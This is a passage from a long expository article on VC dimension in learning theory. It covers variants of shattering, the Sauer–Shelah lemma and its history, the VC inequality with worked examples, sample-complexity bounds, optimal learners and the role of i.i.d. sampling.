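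- the largest size at which it shatters a dense family of sets, meaning that any set of that size can be turned into one that the class shatters by moving its points an arbitrarily small distance.

The third number is unaffected by accidental arrangements such as three points on a line, since a tiny movement removes them. To show that it is at most d, one has to find a set of d+1 points that the class cannot shatter, even after any small enough movement of the points. The number for every set is at most the number for a dense family, which is at most the VC dimension.

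| Class | Every set | A dense family of sets | At least one set (VC dimension) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces in the plane | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Rectangles parallel to the axes | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polygons | 2 | 3 | infinite |
| Sign of sin(wx), positive x | at most 3 | infinite | infinite |

Sontag gives the values for half-spaces. The value for rectangles drops to 2 because they cannot shatter three points that each lie above and to the right of the one before, and small movements of the points do not change that order. The value for convex polygons drops to 3 because a point well inside a triangle stays inside it when the points move slightly.

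The sine class cannot shatter the points 1, 2, 3 and 4. If sin(w) and sin(2w) are positive, w lies between 0 and π/2, apart from full turns. If sin(3w) is also negative, w lies between π/3 and π/2, so sin(4w) is negative too. No w therefore gives the labels +1, +1, −1, +1. But Sontag points out that the class shatters every set of rationally independent numbers, such as 1 and √2. Numbers are rationally independent if combining them with whole-number coefficients gives zero only when all the coefficients are zero. Any finite set of numbers can be made rationally independent by moving the numbers by arbitrarily small amounts, so the shattered sets of each size are dense among all sets of that size.

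### How many parameters a dense family requires

Sontag returned to the third number after a 1995 neural network conference lecture on the result that the VC dimension of some networks grows with the square of the number of weights. Sontag and Sussmann (1997) recall a question from after the lecture in *Mathematical Theory of Neural Networks*, a report to the US Air Force. The questioner wondered whether the sets these networks shatter might all be special in some way, so that the number would grow only linearly if the networks had to shatter all sets in general position, as in Cover's work.

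Sontag (1997), in *Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position' Requires (k-1)/2 Parameters*, confirmed this. The theorem concerns certain classes defined by analytic functions, which are functions that equal a power series near every point. If such a class has p parameters, there is some sample of 2p+2 points that it cannot shatter, and it also cannot shatter any sample close enough to that one. It can therefore shatter a dense family of sets of k points only if k is at most 2p+1, which means p must be at least (k−1)/2. Sontag also proved a slightly weaker version for functions pieced together from analytic parts.

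With p = 1, there would have to be an open set of four-point samples that the class cannot shatter. The sine class has no such open set. It fails on 1, 2, 3 and 4, but it shatters sets of four rationally independent numbers arbitrarily close to them. The theorem therefore does not cover the sine class, although the sine is analytic. Restricting w to positive values of at most 100π removes this obstacle, because every input below 0.01 then gets +1 whatever w is, so the class fails even on an open set of single points.

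Sontag's earlier paper gives an even more extreme example, an S-shaped analytic function σ for which the four-parameter classifiers given by the sign of a + bσ(vx − c) shatter every finite set of numbers, so all three measures are infinite. Sontag adds that such a function is too complicated to have any reasonable finite implementation, and that the example is of theoretical interest only.

Siegel (2023), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, later found a similar contrast for deep networks whose units output the larger of their input and zero. Proofs that such networks have a large VC dimension rely on storing many labels in the digits of a few weights, much as the sine class does with w. Siegel considered N points in a ball that may be extremely close together, at distances exponentially small in N. To fit arbitrary values at such points, the networks need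 a number of parameters proportional to N, so storing labels in the digits of a few weights does not work for irregularly spaced data.

Despite these results, the number for a dense family cannot replace the VC dimension, because it does not bound the generalisation gap for all distributions. For convex polygons the number is 3, but they can fit any labels on data spread around a circle. Sontag and Sussmann left open for future work whether the number could support weaker guarantees that hold only for some distributions.

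### Computing the VC dimension

There is probably no fast way to find the VC dimension of an arbitrary finite class. Suppose the class is given as a table with one row per classifier, one column per point, and a label in each cell. It is easy to check whether the class shatters a given set of columns by looking for every possible labelling among the rows, but there can be too many sets to check. With 1,000 classifiers and 1,000 points, the VC dimension is at most 9, and there are about 2.7 × 10²¹ sets of nine points.

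*The Parameterized Complexity of Computing the VC-Dimension* (Foucaud, Mc Inerney and colleagues, 2025) reviews what is known about this problem. Because a shattered set is no larger than the logarithm of the number of classifiers, trying all candidates takes quasi-polynomial time, roughly the size of the table raised to the power of its logarithm. That is much less than exponential time, so the problem is most likely not NP-hard. But Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed that it is complete for LogNP, a complexity class between P and NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm is also unlikely.

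Approximating the VC dimension is hardly easier than computing it exactly. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a standard conjecture that testing whether certain logical formulas can be satisfied takes exponential time. Assuming a strengthened form of it, Pasin Manurangsi proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the table's size. If a class shatters at least one point, its VC dimension must lie between 1 and the logarithm of the number of classifiers, and under the same assumption no fast algorithm can improve much on those bounds in general.

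Foucaud and colleagues added that, under the same hypothesis, testing every subset of the points is essentially the best possible method if running time is measured by the number of points alone. They also found that the problem is easier for some tables. If each classifier gives +1 to at most D points, a shattered set has at most D points, because one classifier has to give +1 to all of them. An algorithm then only has to check the subsets of each classifier's positive points, of which there are at most 2^D per classifier. If each point gets +1 from only a few classifiers, another algorithm finds a shattered set whose size is equal to the VC dimension or one less.

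These results concern arbitrary tables. For geometric classes, a proof can often replace the search. Richard Dudley showed in 1979 that balls in n-dimensional Euclidean space have VC dimension n+1. His argument uses the fact that, for any two balls, a hyperplane separates the points only in the first from the points only in the second. Suppose balls shatter a set S. For any split of S into two groups, one ball contains the first group and no points of the second, and another contains the second group and no points of the first, so a hyperplane separates the groups. Half-spaces therefore also shatter S, so S has at most n+1 points.

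Do and colleagues note that some authors misquote this result as n+2. One likely reason is that Dudley's notation uses a number that is one more than today's VC dimension. But n+2 is the correct value for a slightly different class, in which a classifier may label either the inside or the outside of a ball +1. In the plane this value is four, consistent with Cover's count for circles.

Do and colleagues also worked out the VC dimension of balls in curved spaces. In hyperbolic space, which researchers use to represent hierarchical data, it is again n+1. On the surface of a sphere, it is n+2 when balls can have any radius, because the outside of a ball is also a ball. It falls to n+1 if every ball must be smaller than a hemisphere. In three or more dimensions, measuring distance with certain norms gives balls with infinite VC dimension.

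## How a finite VC dimension limits the number of labellings

A class with VC dimension 3 can produce at most 15 of the 16 possible labellings of any four points. For 100 points, it can produce at most 166,751 of about 1.27 × 10³⁰ possible labellings. Both limits follow from the Sauer–Shelah lemma, which uses the VC dimension to bound the number of labellings a class can produce on a sample of any size.

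### The growth function

The growth function of a hypothesis class, written G(m) here, is the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on any m points. For some of the classes above, we can work it out directly:

- Thresholds of the form "pass from t upward" give m + 1.
- An interval passes an unbroken run of students in order of grade. The first and last student determine the run, so there are m(m+1)/2 runs. Adding the labelling in which everyone fails gives m(m+1)/2 + 1.
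- Lines in the plane give m² − m + 2, by Cover's count.
- Convex polygons give 2^m, because they shatter any number of points on a circle.

For six points, these come to 7, 22, 32 and 64.

A class shatters some set of m points exactly when its growth function G(m) equals 2^m, so the VC dimension is the largest m for which this holds. G(m) is the maximum number of labellings over all sets of m points, so a particular sample may allow fewer, for instance because some of its points coincide, but never more. *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (Sutherland, 2025) points out that the growth function, like the VC dimension, therefore does not depend on the distribution of the data.

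### The lemma

If a class has VC dimension d, then for every m

G(m) ≤ (m choose 0) + (m choose 1) + … + (m choose d).

The right-hand side is the number of ways to pick at most d of the m points. If m is at most d, this counts all 2^m subsets, so the lemma gives no restriction. If m is d+1, it counts every subset except the full set, so the lemma only implies that the class misses at least one labelling, which already follows from the definition of VC dimension. The restriction becomes severe when m is much larger than d, because the class must miss at least one labelling of every group of d+1 points in the sample.

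The class can produce at most a fraction of all labellings equal to the sum divided by 2^m. This fraction is also the probability of getting at most d heads in m tosses of a fair coin. It is 1/2 when m = 2d + 1, and smaller for every larger m. So no class with VC dimension 3 can produce more than half the labellings of seven points. If fair coin tosses decide the results of 20 students, the probability that such a class can fit them perfectly is at most 1,351/1,048,576, or about 1 in 776.

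### A proof by counting shattered sets

The shortest proof uses a stronger statement, which Sutherland credits to Pajor: on any finite set S, a class shatters at least as many subsets of S as it produces labellings of S. The empty set counts as shattered because it has only one labelling, which any classifier produces.

In a small example from Karlin, a class produces five labellings of three students, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail: 011, 110, 101, 100 and 111. The class shatters the empty set, each student alone, and the pair of the second and third students. It shatters no other subset, because the first student never fails together with either of the others. The class therefore shatters five subsets, the same as its number of labellings.

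The general proof is by induction on the number of labellings, L:

1. If L = 1, the class shatters the empty set, so the statement holds.
2. If L is 2 or more, at least two labellings differ at some point x. Divide the labellings into those that give x the label +1 and those that give it −1. Both groups have fewer than L labellings, so we can assume that each group shatters at least as many subsets as it has members.
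3. None of these subsets contains x, because x has the same label throughout each group.
4. If only one group shatters a subset T, then T adds one to the total for the two groups, and the class as a whole also shatters T.
5. If both groups shatter T, then T adds two to the total. But the class then shatters both T and T together with x: the first group supplies every labelling of T with x labelled +1, and the second group supplies every labelling of T with x labelled −1. The larger subset contains x, so it is not among those already counted.
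6. The class therefore shatters at least as many subsets as the two groups' totals added together, which is at least L.

In Karlin's example, we can split the labellings by the first student's result. The group in which this student fails has one labelling, 011, and shatters only the empty set. The group in which the student passes has four labellings and shatters the empty set, the second student, the third student, and the pair. Both groups shatter the empty set, so we count it once as itself and once as the subset that contains only the first student, which the five labellings together shatter.

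The lemma follows from the stronger statement. A class with VC dimension d shatters no subset with more than d points, so the number of subsets it shatters is at most the number of subsets with d points or fewer, which is the sum of binomials. By the stronger statement, the number of labellings is at most the number of shattered subsets, so it is also at most this sum.

### A simpler formula

When m is at least d and d is at least 1, the sum of binomials is at most (em/d)^d, where e is about 2.718. Sutherland derives this in three steps:

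1. Multiply each term (m choose i) by (m/d)^(d−i). Since m/d is at least 1 and i is at most d, no term gets smaller.
2. Add the corresponding terms for i from d+1 to m, which are all positive. Taking out the common factor (m/d)^d leaves the sum of (m choose i) × (d/m)^i over all i from 0 to m.
3. By the binomial theorem, that sum equals (1 + d/m)^m. Since 1 + x is never more than e^x, this is at most e^d. The product is (m/d)^d × e^d, or (em/d)^d.

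The formula makes it easy to see that the bound grows like a fixed power of m, but it is loose for small samples. For d = 3, it is larger than 2^m, the number of possible labellings of m points, for every m from 3 to 9, so it rules out no labellings in that range.

### A worst case over all classes

Lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, so their exact counts can be compared with the bounds for d = 3:

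| Points m | All labellings, 2^m | Sauer–Shelah bound, d = 3 | (em/3)³, rounded | Lines in the plane, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 48 | 14 |
| 6 | 64 | 42 | 161 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,351 | 5,951 | 382 |
| 100 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 166,751 | 743,909 | 9,902 |

Lines produce fewer labellings than the lemma allows from four points on, and the ratio of the bound to the actual number grows with m. No smaller bound would hold for every class with VC dimension 3, because some of these classes reach the lemma's bound. One consists of all classifiers that give +1 to at most three points of the plane and −1 to everything else. It shatters any three points but can never give +1 to four, so its VC dimension is 3. On six points it produces all 42 labellings with at most three +1's. Thresholds and intervals also reach the bound for their VC dimensions, 1 and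 2 respectively.

Other classes produce far fewer labellings than the bound allows. One example is the class of eight classifiers that label three fixed points in every possible way and give −1 everywhere else. Its VC dimension is again 3, but it produces at most eight labellings of any set of points. We therefore cannot tell from a VC dimension of 3 alone whether a class can produce only eight labellings of 100 points or as many as 166,751.

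*Vapnik-Chervonenkis density in some theories without the independence property, I* (2011) describes this difference with a second number, the VC density. This is the growth exponent of G(m), defined as the infimum of all r for which G(m) is at most a constant times m^r. It is 3 for the classifiers with at most three +1's, 2 for lines and 0 for the class with eight members. The lemma implies that the VC density never exceeds the VC dimension. For half-spaces in n dimensions, Cover's formula gives a VC density of n, one less than their VC dimension.

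The number of labellings also limits how many mistakes a forecaster has to make. Topics in Learning Theory's *The Combinatorial Core of Learning* (2026) considers a fixed set of points whose labels are revealed one at a time. Suppose that a teacher knows two grades for each of 100 students, and that some line separates those who will pass from those who will fail. The teacher lists every labelling that lines can produce and predicts each student's result by majority vote among the labellings still on the list. After each result, the teacher crosses out the labellings that don't match it. Each mistaken prediction removes at least half of the list, and the true labelling always stays on it. With at most 9,902 labellings, the teacher can therefore make no more than 13 mistakes. For any other class with VC dimension 3, the limit is 17. If every labelling were possible, the limit would be 100,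 the number of students.

### Nothing between polynomial and exponential growth

The growth function G(m) of a class can behave in only two ways. If the VC dimension is infinite, G(m) = 2^m for every m. If the VC dimension is a finite number d, G(m) = 2^m for m up to d. For larger m, G(m) is at most (em/d)^d, which is a polynomial in m, or at most 1 if d = 0.

This rules out many growth rates. For example, no class has G(m) close to 1.01^m for all large m, because 1.01^m eventually exceeds every polynomial. The VC dimension would then have to be infinite, which would make G(m) exactly 2^m. If there is even one sample size, such as four points for lines, at which no set receives every possible labelling, then G(m) grows at most polynomially for all larger samples.

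The lemma gives only a polynomial upper bound on the growth function. The function itself does not have to be a polynomial, and *Vapnik-Chervonenkis density in some theories without the independence property, I* notes that for some classes with finite VC dimension, it does not even settle down to a fixed power of m.

Polynomial growth also helps little when the sample is not much larger than the VC dimension. For example, half-spaces in 100 dimensions have polynomial growth but can still fit almost any labelling of 150 points.

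### Several discoveries of one lemma

Vapnik and Chervonenkis announced a version of the lemma in their 1968 note. According to Bottou, they probably left out the proof because of the three-page limit. They gave the proof in their 1971 paper, where they add one point at a time, much as Cover did for hyperplanes.

The number of labellings of m points is again the number of labellings of the first m−1 points plus the number of these that extend both ways, with either label for the last point. If the class has VC dimension d, the labellings that extend both ways cannot shatter any d points, since the class would then shatter those d points together with the last one. Let B(m, d) be the largest number of labellings that any class with VC dimension at most d can produce on m points. Then

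B(m, d) ≤ B(m−1, d) + B(m−1, d−1).

This recursion resembles Cover's, but with the VC dimension in place of the dimension of the space and an inequality in place of the equation. The sums of binomials satisfy the same recursion with equality, so the lemma follows by induction from the starting values. If d = 0, no point can get both labels, so there is only one labelling and B(m, 0) = 1.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis started from a looser value, which allowed up to m labellings in this case, so their bound has an extra term, (m choose d+1). For d = 3 and 100 points, their bound is just under 4,087,976, compared with 166,751 in the sharp version. They then simplified it to m^(d+1) + 1, or about 100 million, which still showed that growth is either exponential or polynomial. *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma*, a longer account on Bottou's website, credits Richard Dudley with pointing out the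 extra term and adds that the term matters little for learning theory.

Norbert Sauer published the sharp bound in 1972. The only motivation his paper gives is that Paul Erdős had passed the question on to him. Sauer later told Bottou that Erdős had raised it during a visit to Calgary and that the proof took a few weeks at most. Bottou suspects that the question goes back to the 1968 note, or to Dudley's review of it, but has not been able to confirm this.

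Shelah reached the same bound from mathematical logic in *A Combinatorial Problem* (1972). The paper is mainly about infinite sets and states the finite result in one sentence, without proof. Shelah credits the result to himself and Micha Perles, and adds that Sauer later proved it independently. According to a story Sauer passed on to Bottou, Shelah asked Perles to prove the lemma, both forgot about it, and Shelah later asked Perles to prove it again.

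Keskin (2022), in *Sauer-Shelah Lemma*, formalised both the lemma and the stronger statement about shattered sets in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks proofs by computer. Mathlib, the mathematical library of the proof assistant Lean, also contains both results (*Shattering families*).

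## From VC dimension to a bound on generalisation error

Suppose that a school settles on the rule "pass from 50 points upward" before it has seen any exam results, and then checks the rule on m students. The rule is right or wrong about each student, so its errors behave like heads in m tosses of a biased coin. The coin's chance of heads is the rule's generalisation error. Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality in 1963 that limits how far the fraction of heads can stray from this chance. For any gap ε greater than 0,

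P(|empirical error − generalisation error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²),

where exp(x) is e to the power x. The right-hand side equals 5% when ε = √(ln 40 / 2m), which is 0.136 for 100 students and 0.043 for 1,000. If the rule errs on 12 of 100 students, the school can therefore be 95% confident that its generalisation error is below about 26%. The 95% refers to the draw of the students: at most one sample in 20 has a larger gap.

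### Choosing after seeing the data

Hoeffding's inequality requires a classifier that does not depend on the sample. Seldin explains why with an argument about exchanging students. If the school fixes a rule in advance, any student in the sample could be exchanged with a new one without affecting the rule. If the school instead picks the rule that fits the sample best, an exchange might change which rule it picks. That rule is tailored to the students in the sample, so its empirical error is, on average, lower than its error on new students.

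The inequality fails badly for the memorising rule, whose gap is 1/2 for every sample size. For a rule fixed in advance and a sample of 100 students, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a gap that large to about 4 in 10²².

The remedy is to bound the gap for all classifiers in the class at once, so that the bound covers whichever one the learner picks. For a finite class, this uses the union bound, which is the fact that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. With M classifiers, the probability that any of them has a gap of ε or more is therefore at most 2M exp(−2mε²). The permitted gap grows slowly with M because it depends only on the logarithm of M. For 100 students and 1,000 rules, it is 0.23, compared with 0.136 for a single rule.

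This bound is useless for lines in the plane, because there are infinitely many of them. But two lines that agree on the label of every student in the sample have the same empirical error, so a finite sample divides the lines into finitely many groups. Lines in the same group can still have different generalisation errors, because generalisation error depends on the whole plane. Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by replacing the generalisation error with the error on a second sample.

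### The VC inequality

For a class with growth function G and a sample of m i.i.d. pairs, the VC inequality states that

P(some classifier in the class has a gap above ε, in either direction) ≤ 4 G(2m) exp(−mε²/8).

If mε² is less than 2, the right-hand side is more than 3 and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the proof has four steps:

1. **Compare with a second sample.** Imagine another m pairs from the same distribution, known as a ghost sample because nobody has to collect it. Suppose that some classifier f has a gap above ε on the real sample. The ghost sample played no part in singling out f, so f's error rate there has a variance of at most 1/(4m). By Chebyshev's inequality, this error rate is within ε/2 of the generalisation error with probability at least 1 − 1/(mε²), which is at least 1/2. Whenever it is, f's error rates on the two samples differ by more than ε/2. The probability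 of a gap above ε is therefore at most twice the probability that some classifier's error rates on the two samples differ by more than ε/2.
2. **Swap at random.** Pair the first real point with the first ghost point, the second with the second, and so on. Toss a fair coin for each pair, and swap its members if the coin lands heads. All the points are independent and have the same distribution, so swapping does not change the probability from step 1. Now hold the 2m points fixed, so that only the coins are random, and consider one classifier. A pair affects the difference between the error rates only if the classifier errs on exactly one of its members, and then the coin decides which sample gets the error. The difference is an average of m independent terms, each of which is either always 0 or equally likely to be +1 or −1. A version of Hoeffding's inequality for such terms limits the probability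 of a difference above ε/2 to 2 exp(−mε²/8).
3. **Count labellings.** The class produces at most G(2m) labellings of the 2m points. Two classifiers with the same labelling make the same errors, however the coins land, so there are at most G(2m) different cases.
4. **Take a union bound.** Adding up the cases gives 2 G(2m) exp(−mε²/8), and the factor of two from step 1 turns this into the stated bound.

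If the VC dimension is finite, G(2m) grows at most polynomially in m, so the exponential factor drives the bound towards zero as m increases. If the VC dimension is infinite, G(2m) is 4^m, which grows faster than the exponential factor shrinks for every ε up to 1, so the bound never falls below 1.

### Half-planes at 95% confidence

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives a permitted gap of ε = √(8 ln(80 G(2m)) / m). For lines in the plane, Cover's count gives G(2m) = 4m² − 2m + 2.

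| Students m | One classifier fixed in advance | All lines, exact count | All lines, Sauer–Shelah bound for d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 1.09 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 5,000 | 0.019 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

A permitted gap of 1.09 is uninformative, because no error rate exceeds 1. The permitted gap drops below 1/2 only at about 600 students. If a line misclassifies 5% of 1,000 students, the inequality guarantees only that its generalisation error is at most about 45%. With 5,000 students and the same error rate, this upper bound falls to 24%.

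Replacing the exact count with the Sauer–Shelah bound changes the error bound little, because the error bound depends only on the logarithm of the count. Much more of the looseness comes from the method of proof. Sutherland gives a different proof, which averages over random signs instead of bounding each labelling separately. It shows that, with 95% confidence, the generalisation error exceeds the empirical error by at most √(2 ln G(m) / m) + √(ln 20 / 2m). For lines, this is 0.55 for 100 students, 0.20 for 1,000 and 0.10 for 5,000, about half the values in the table.

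Some looseness would remain with any constants, because a bound that holds for every distribution has to cover the least favourable one.

### How fast the gap shrinks

For any class with VC dimension d, (2em/d)^d can replace G(2m) when 2m is at least d. If δ is the permitted probability of failure, the gap is then at most

√((8/m) × (d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ))).

The bound depends mainly on the ratio of m to d, and halving the gap takes roughly four times as much data. For half-spaces on 100 measurements, where d = 101, the formula requires about 870,000 samples to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence.

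The gap in this formula is of order √(d ln(m/d)/m). The union bound treats each labelling as a separate risk. A finer method called chaining removes the logarithm by using the fact that similar labellings tend to have large gaps on the same samples. This gives a gap of order √(d/m), the general rate for classes of finite VC dimension.

A bound on all the gaps also justifies empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the classifier with the lowest empirical error. Suppose no classifier in the class has a gap above ε, and call the one with the lowest generalisation error the best classifier. The chosen classifier's generalisation error is at most its empirical error plus ε. Its empirical error is no higher than the best classifier's empirical error, which is at most the best classifier's generalisation error plus ε. The chosen classifier's generalisation error is therefore within 2ε of the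 best classifier's.

The formula can also be used to choose between classes. In structural risk minimisation, a method due to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, the learner arranges classes in order of increasing VC dimension and picks the classifier with the lowest sum of empirical error and permitted gap. This sum is valid only if all the bounds hold together, so the learner divides the permitted probability of failure among the classes before seeing the data. Seldin suggests, for example, giving the i-th class a share of 1/(i(i+1)), because these shares add up to 1 over infinitely many classes. For 5,000 students and half-space classifiers that use one, two or three grades, dividing a 5% probability of failure this way gives permitted gaps of 0.155, 0.198 and 0.231. If the lowest empirical errors are 20%, 12% and 11%, the sums are 0.355, 0.318 and 0.341. The learner therefore uses two grades, since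 adding the third lowers the empirical error by one percentage point but raises the permitted gap by more than three.

### When some classifier is perfect

If some classifier in the class makes no errors, the error of a classifier that fits the sample perfectly shrinks much faster, like d/m up to a logarithm, because error counts vary much less when errors are rare. For example, a fixed classifier with a generalisation error of 10% classifies 100 students all correctly with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality, which covers a gap of 0.1 at any level of error, gives only an upper bound of exp(−2), or about 14%, on this probability.

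The ghost sample extends this to a whole class. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on the real sample but has a generalisation error above ε. If εm is at least 8, it makes at least εm/2 errors on the ghost sample with probability at least 1/2. After random swaps, these errors all end up in the ghost sample only if every coin involved lands the right way, which has probability at most 2^(−εm/2). The probability that the class contains such a classifier is therefore at most 2 G(2m) 2^(−εm/2).

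The exponent now contains ε instead of ε². With 95% confidence, a line that fits the training data perfectly has a generalisation error of at most 41% with 100 students, 5.5% with 1,000 and 1.3% with 5,000.

### Lower bounds and the learnability theorem

No learning method can do much better than these rates on every distribution. When the class contains a perfect classifier, *VC Theory Overview* (Skalse, 2023) gives a lower bound of (d−1)/(32ε) examples, below which every method fails on some distribution. One such distribution uses d points that the class shatters. One point has probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d−1 share the remaining 8ε equally. A sample of (d−1)/(32ε) examples contains on average only (d−1)/4 draws from these rare points, so the learner sees at most about a quarter of them. Since the class shatters the points, the unseen ones could have any labels. If those labels were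 chosen by coin tosses, the learner would get half of them wrong on average, for an error of about 8ε × 3/4 × 1/2 = 3ε.

The upper and lower bounds on sample size depend on d and ε in the same way, up to a logarithmic factor, but their constants differ greatly. For half-spaces on 100 measurements, with 1% error and 99% confidence, the lower bound is 312 examples and the ghost-sample upper bound is about 282,000.

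When no classifier in the class is perfect, the learner needs on the order of d/ε² examples. The labels on a shattered set may be random, with a slight bias towards +1 or −1 at each point. Telling a coin with a 51% chance of heads from one with a 49% chance takes thousands of tosses, and in general, detecting a bias of size ε takes about 1/ε² tosses. The learner has to detect the bias at each of the d points.

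Together, the upper and lower bounds give the central theorem of the subject. Apart from technical conditions on measurability, the following statements about a class are equivalent:

- Its VC dimension is finite.
- Empirical error converges to generalisation error for all its classifiers at once, at a rate that holds for every distribution.
- Empirical risk minimisation comes within any ε of the best classifier in the class, with any confidence below 100%, from a sample whose size does not depend on the distribution.
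- Some learning method achieves this.

The first statement implies the second by the VC inequality, and the second implies the third by the argument about 2ε. The fourth follows immediately. To get back to the first, we need to show that no method can learn a class of infinite VC dimension in this sense. Seldin illustrates why with an example. A learner has to predict from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or odd day. There are 2m students, the class contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to the ID numbers, and the learner sees m students. At least half of the students remain unseen, and the learner can only guess about them, so the expected error is at least 1/4. A class of infinite VC dimension shatters some set of 2m points for every m, so the same argument applies at every sample size.

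The theorem concerns sample sizes that work for all distributions, and more is possible if the sample size can depend on the distribution. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf cite Charles Stone's 1977 theorem about the rule that labels a new point by a majority vote among its k nearest training points. If k keeps growing with the sample but becomes a vanishing fraction of it, the rule's error approaches the lowest possible error for every distribution. These rules can fit labellings of any complexity, but the number of examples they need depends on the distribution and can be arbitrarily large.

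### Learners that remove the logarithm

When the class contains a perfect classifier, empirical risk minimisation can have an error of order d ln(m/d)/m, while the lower bound is d/m. According to *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025), the logarithm is unavoidable in the worst case for every method that must output a member of the class. A method that combines several members can avoid it.

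Steve Hanneke found the first such method in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015). It trains classifiers on many overlapping parts of the sample and takes a majority vote. It needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, which matches the lower bound. In 2023 Kasper Green Larsen proved that bagging, a much older method in which each voter trains on a random resample of the data, is also optimal.

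*Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proves that three voters are enough. The learner divides the sample into three equal parts, finds a classifier that fits each part perfectly, and takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three classifiers are wrong, and because they trained on independent data, their errors seldom overlap much. The result settled a conjecture from 2024. Rawal first had a longer proof, and GPT-5.5 Pro then helped to find the short one. The error is guaranteed to be at most 10⁷ × (d + ln(1/δ))/m, so for lines at 95% confidence the bound only falls below 1 at about 60 million examples. Such results establish how fast the error falls as the sample grows, but they have no direct use for choosing a sample size.

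AdaBoost, a popular method that also combines classifiers by voting, does not reach the optimal rate. It adds classifiers one at a time, each time giving more weight to the examples that the current vote gets wrong. *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (Høgsgaard, 2026) proves an upper bound on AdaBoost's error that matches a known lower bound, and both contain the logarithm. The proof again uses a ghost sample, but one smaller than the training sample.

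Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, covered the cases between a perfect classifier and a poor one. Let L be the lowest generalisation error in the class. Their learner exceeds L by at most a constant times

√(L(d + ln(1/δ))/m) + (d + ln(1/δ))/m,

which matches the lower bound for every L. If L is 0, only the second term remains, and the rate is d/m. If L is well above 0, the first term dominates, and the rate is √(d/m). Take d = 10 and m = 10,000, and ignore the constant and the confidence terms. The excess is then 0.001 if the best classifier is perfect, about 0.004 if it errs on 1% of cases, and about 0.017 if it errs on 25%. Empirical risk minimisation comes close to this bound but has extra logarithmic factors.

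The best error can be above zero because the labels are noisy or because the true rule is not in the class. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) studied only the second case, where the input determines the label. The number of examples needed then depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its classifiers disagree. If K is infinite, as it is for lines, the number still grows like 1/ε². If K is finite, it is at most of order K^(1/3) d^(2/3)/ε, ignoring logarithms and terms for the confidence level, and some classes do need this many. For infinite K, Ben-David and colleagues bound the 1/ε² term from below with one variant of the VC dimension and from above with another. They left open whether the two variants ever differ.

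### Where the proof needs i.i.d. sampling

Counting labellings requires no assumption about where the data come from, but the other parts of the argument need assumptions. Step 1 relies on independence to keep the error rate on the ghost sample close to its expected value, and on identical distributions to make that value the generalisation error. Step 2 relies on both when it swaps points. The bound applies to new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the sample.

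An exercise in Seldin's book shows what can happen without independence. Suppose a rule errs on half of all students, and a clerk draws one student at random and enters the same record m times. Every entry has the right distribution, but the empirical error is either 0 or 1, so it differs from the true error by 1/2 however large m is.

Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, object that nobody can verify i.i.d. sampling from an infinite population, even in principle. They propose to start with two given datasets and prove, without any probability, that

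error on the second ≤ error on the first + a measure of how dissimilar the two are.

Statistical assumptions are used only afterwards, to describe when the dissimilarity is small. One result concerns a learner that picks the function with the smallest norm, a measure of the function's size, among those that fit the first dataset exactly. For suitable norms, this function's mean squared error on the second dataset is at most D² times the increase in squared norm needed to fit both datasets. D measures how much a function can vary on the second dataset's inputs if it has norm 1 and is zero on all the first dataset's inputs.

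Raginsky and Recht add that this approach does not carry over directly to uniform-convergence bounds that exploit exchangeability, as the swap in step 2 does. The number of labellings depends only on geometry, and it does not limit how much a classifier's error can differ between two given datasets. A line can fit one dataset perfectly and misclassify every point in the other. Differences this large become improbable only when the points are assigned to the two datasets at random.

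That chance can come from a random split of existing records instead of from an infinite population. If a researcher arranges 2,000 records in pairs and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which member goes to the training half, steps 2 to 4 hold wherever the records came from. With probability 95%, no line's error rates on the two halves differ by more than about 0.19. This guarantee covers only those 2,000 records, not new cases.

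### Independent draws from several sources

The proof also works, with one change, for the investigator who takes exactly 70 students from school A and 30 from school B, although these draws are not identically distributed. Each student in the ghost sample must come from the same school as the real student they are paired with. Both members of a pair then have the same distribution, so swapping them still leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Other proofs, including Seldin's, shuffle all 2m points together, which would change the joint distribution here because it could put students from B in places meant for A.

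The expected error rate on this ghost sample is 0.7 times the error on A plus 0.3 times the error on B. The VC inequality therefore bounds the gap between the empirical error and this weighted average, with the same constants and the same values for lines as before. The argument works even if every student comes from a different school.

The bound applies to the average error over all students, so the error at one school can be much higher. Suppose B supplies a tenth of the students and grades at both schools are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A passes students with a grade of 50 or more, and B passes everyone. The rule "pass from 50 upward" makes no errors at A but misclassifies half the students at B. Its average error is 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 50% = 5%.

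More data would not lead the learner to a threshold with lower error on B. Lowering the threshold by one point corrects the prediction for 1% of B's students, or 0.1% of all students, but makes it wrong for 1% of A's, or 0.9% of all students. The threshold at 50 has the lowest average error, so empirical risk minimisation settles near it as the sample grows.

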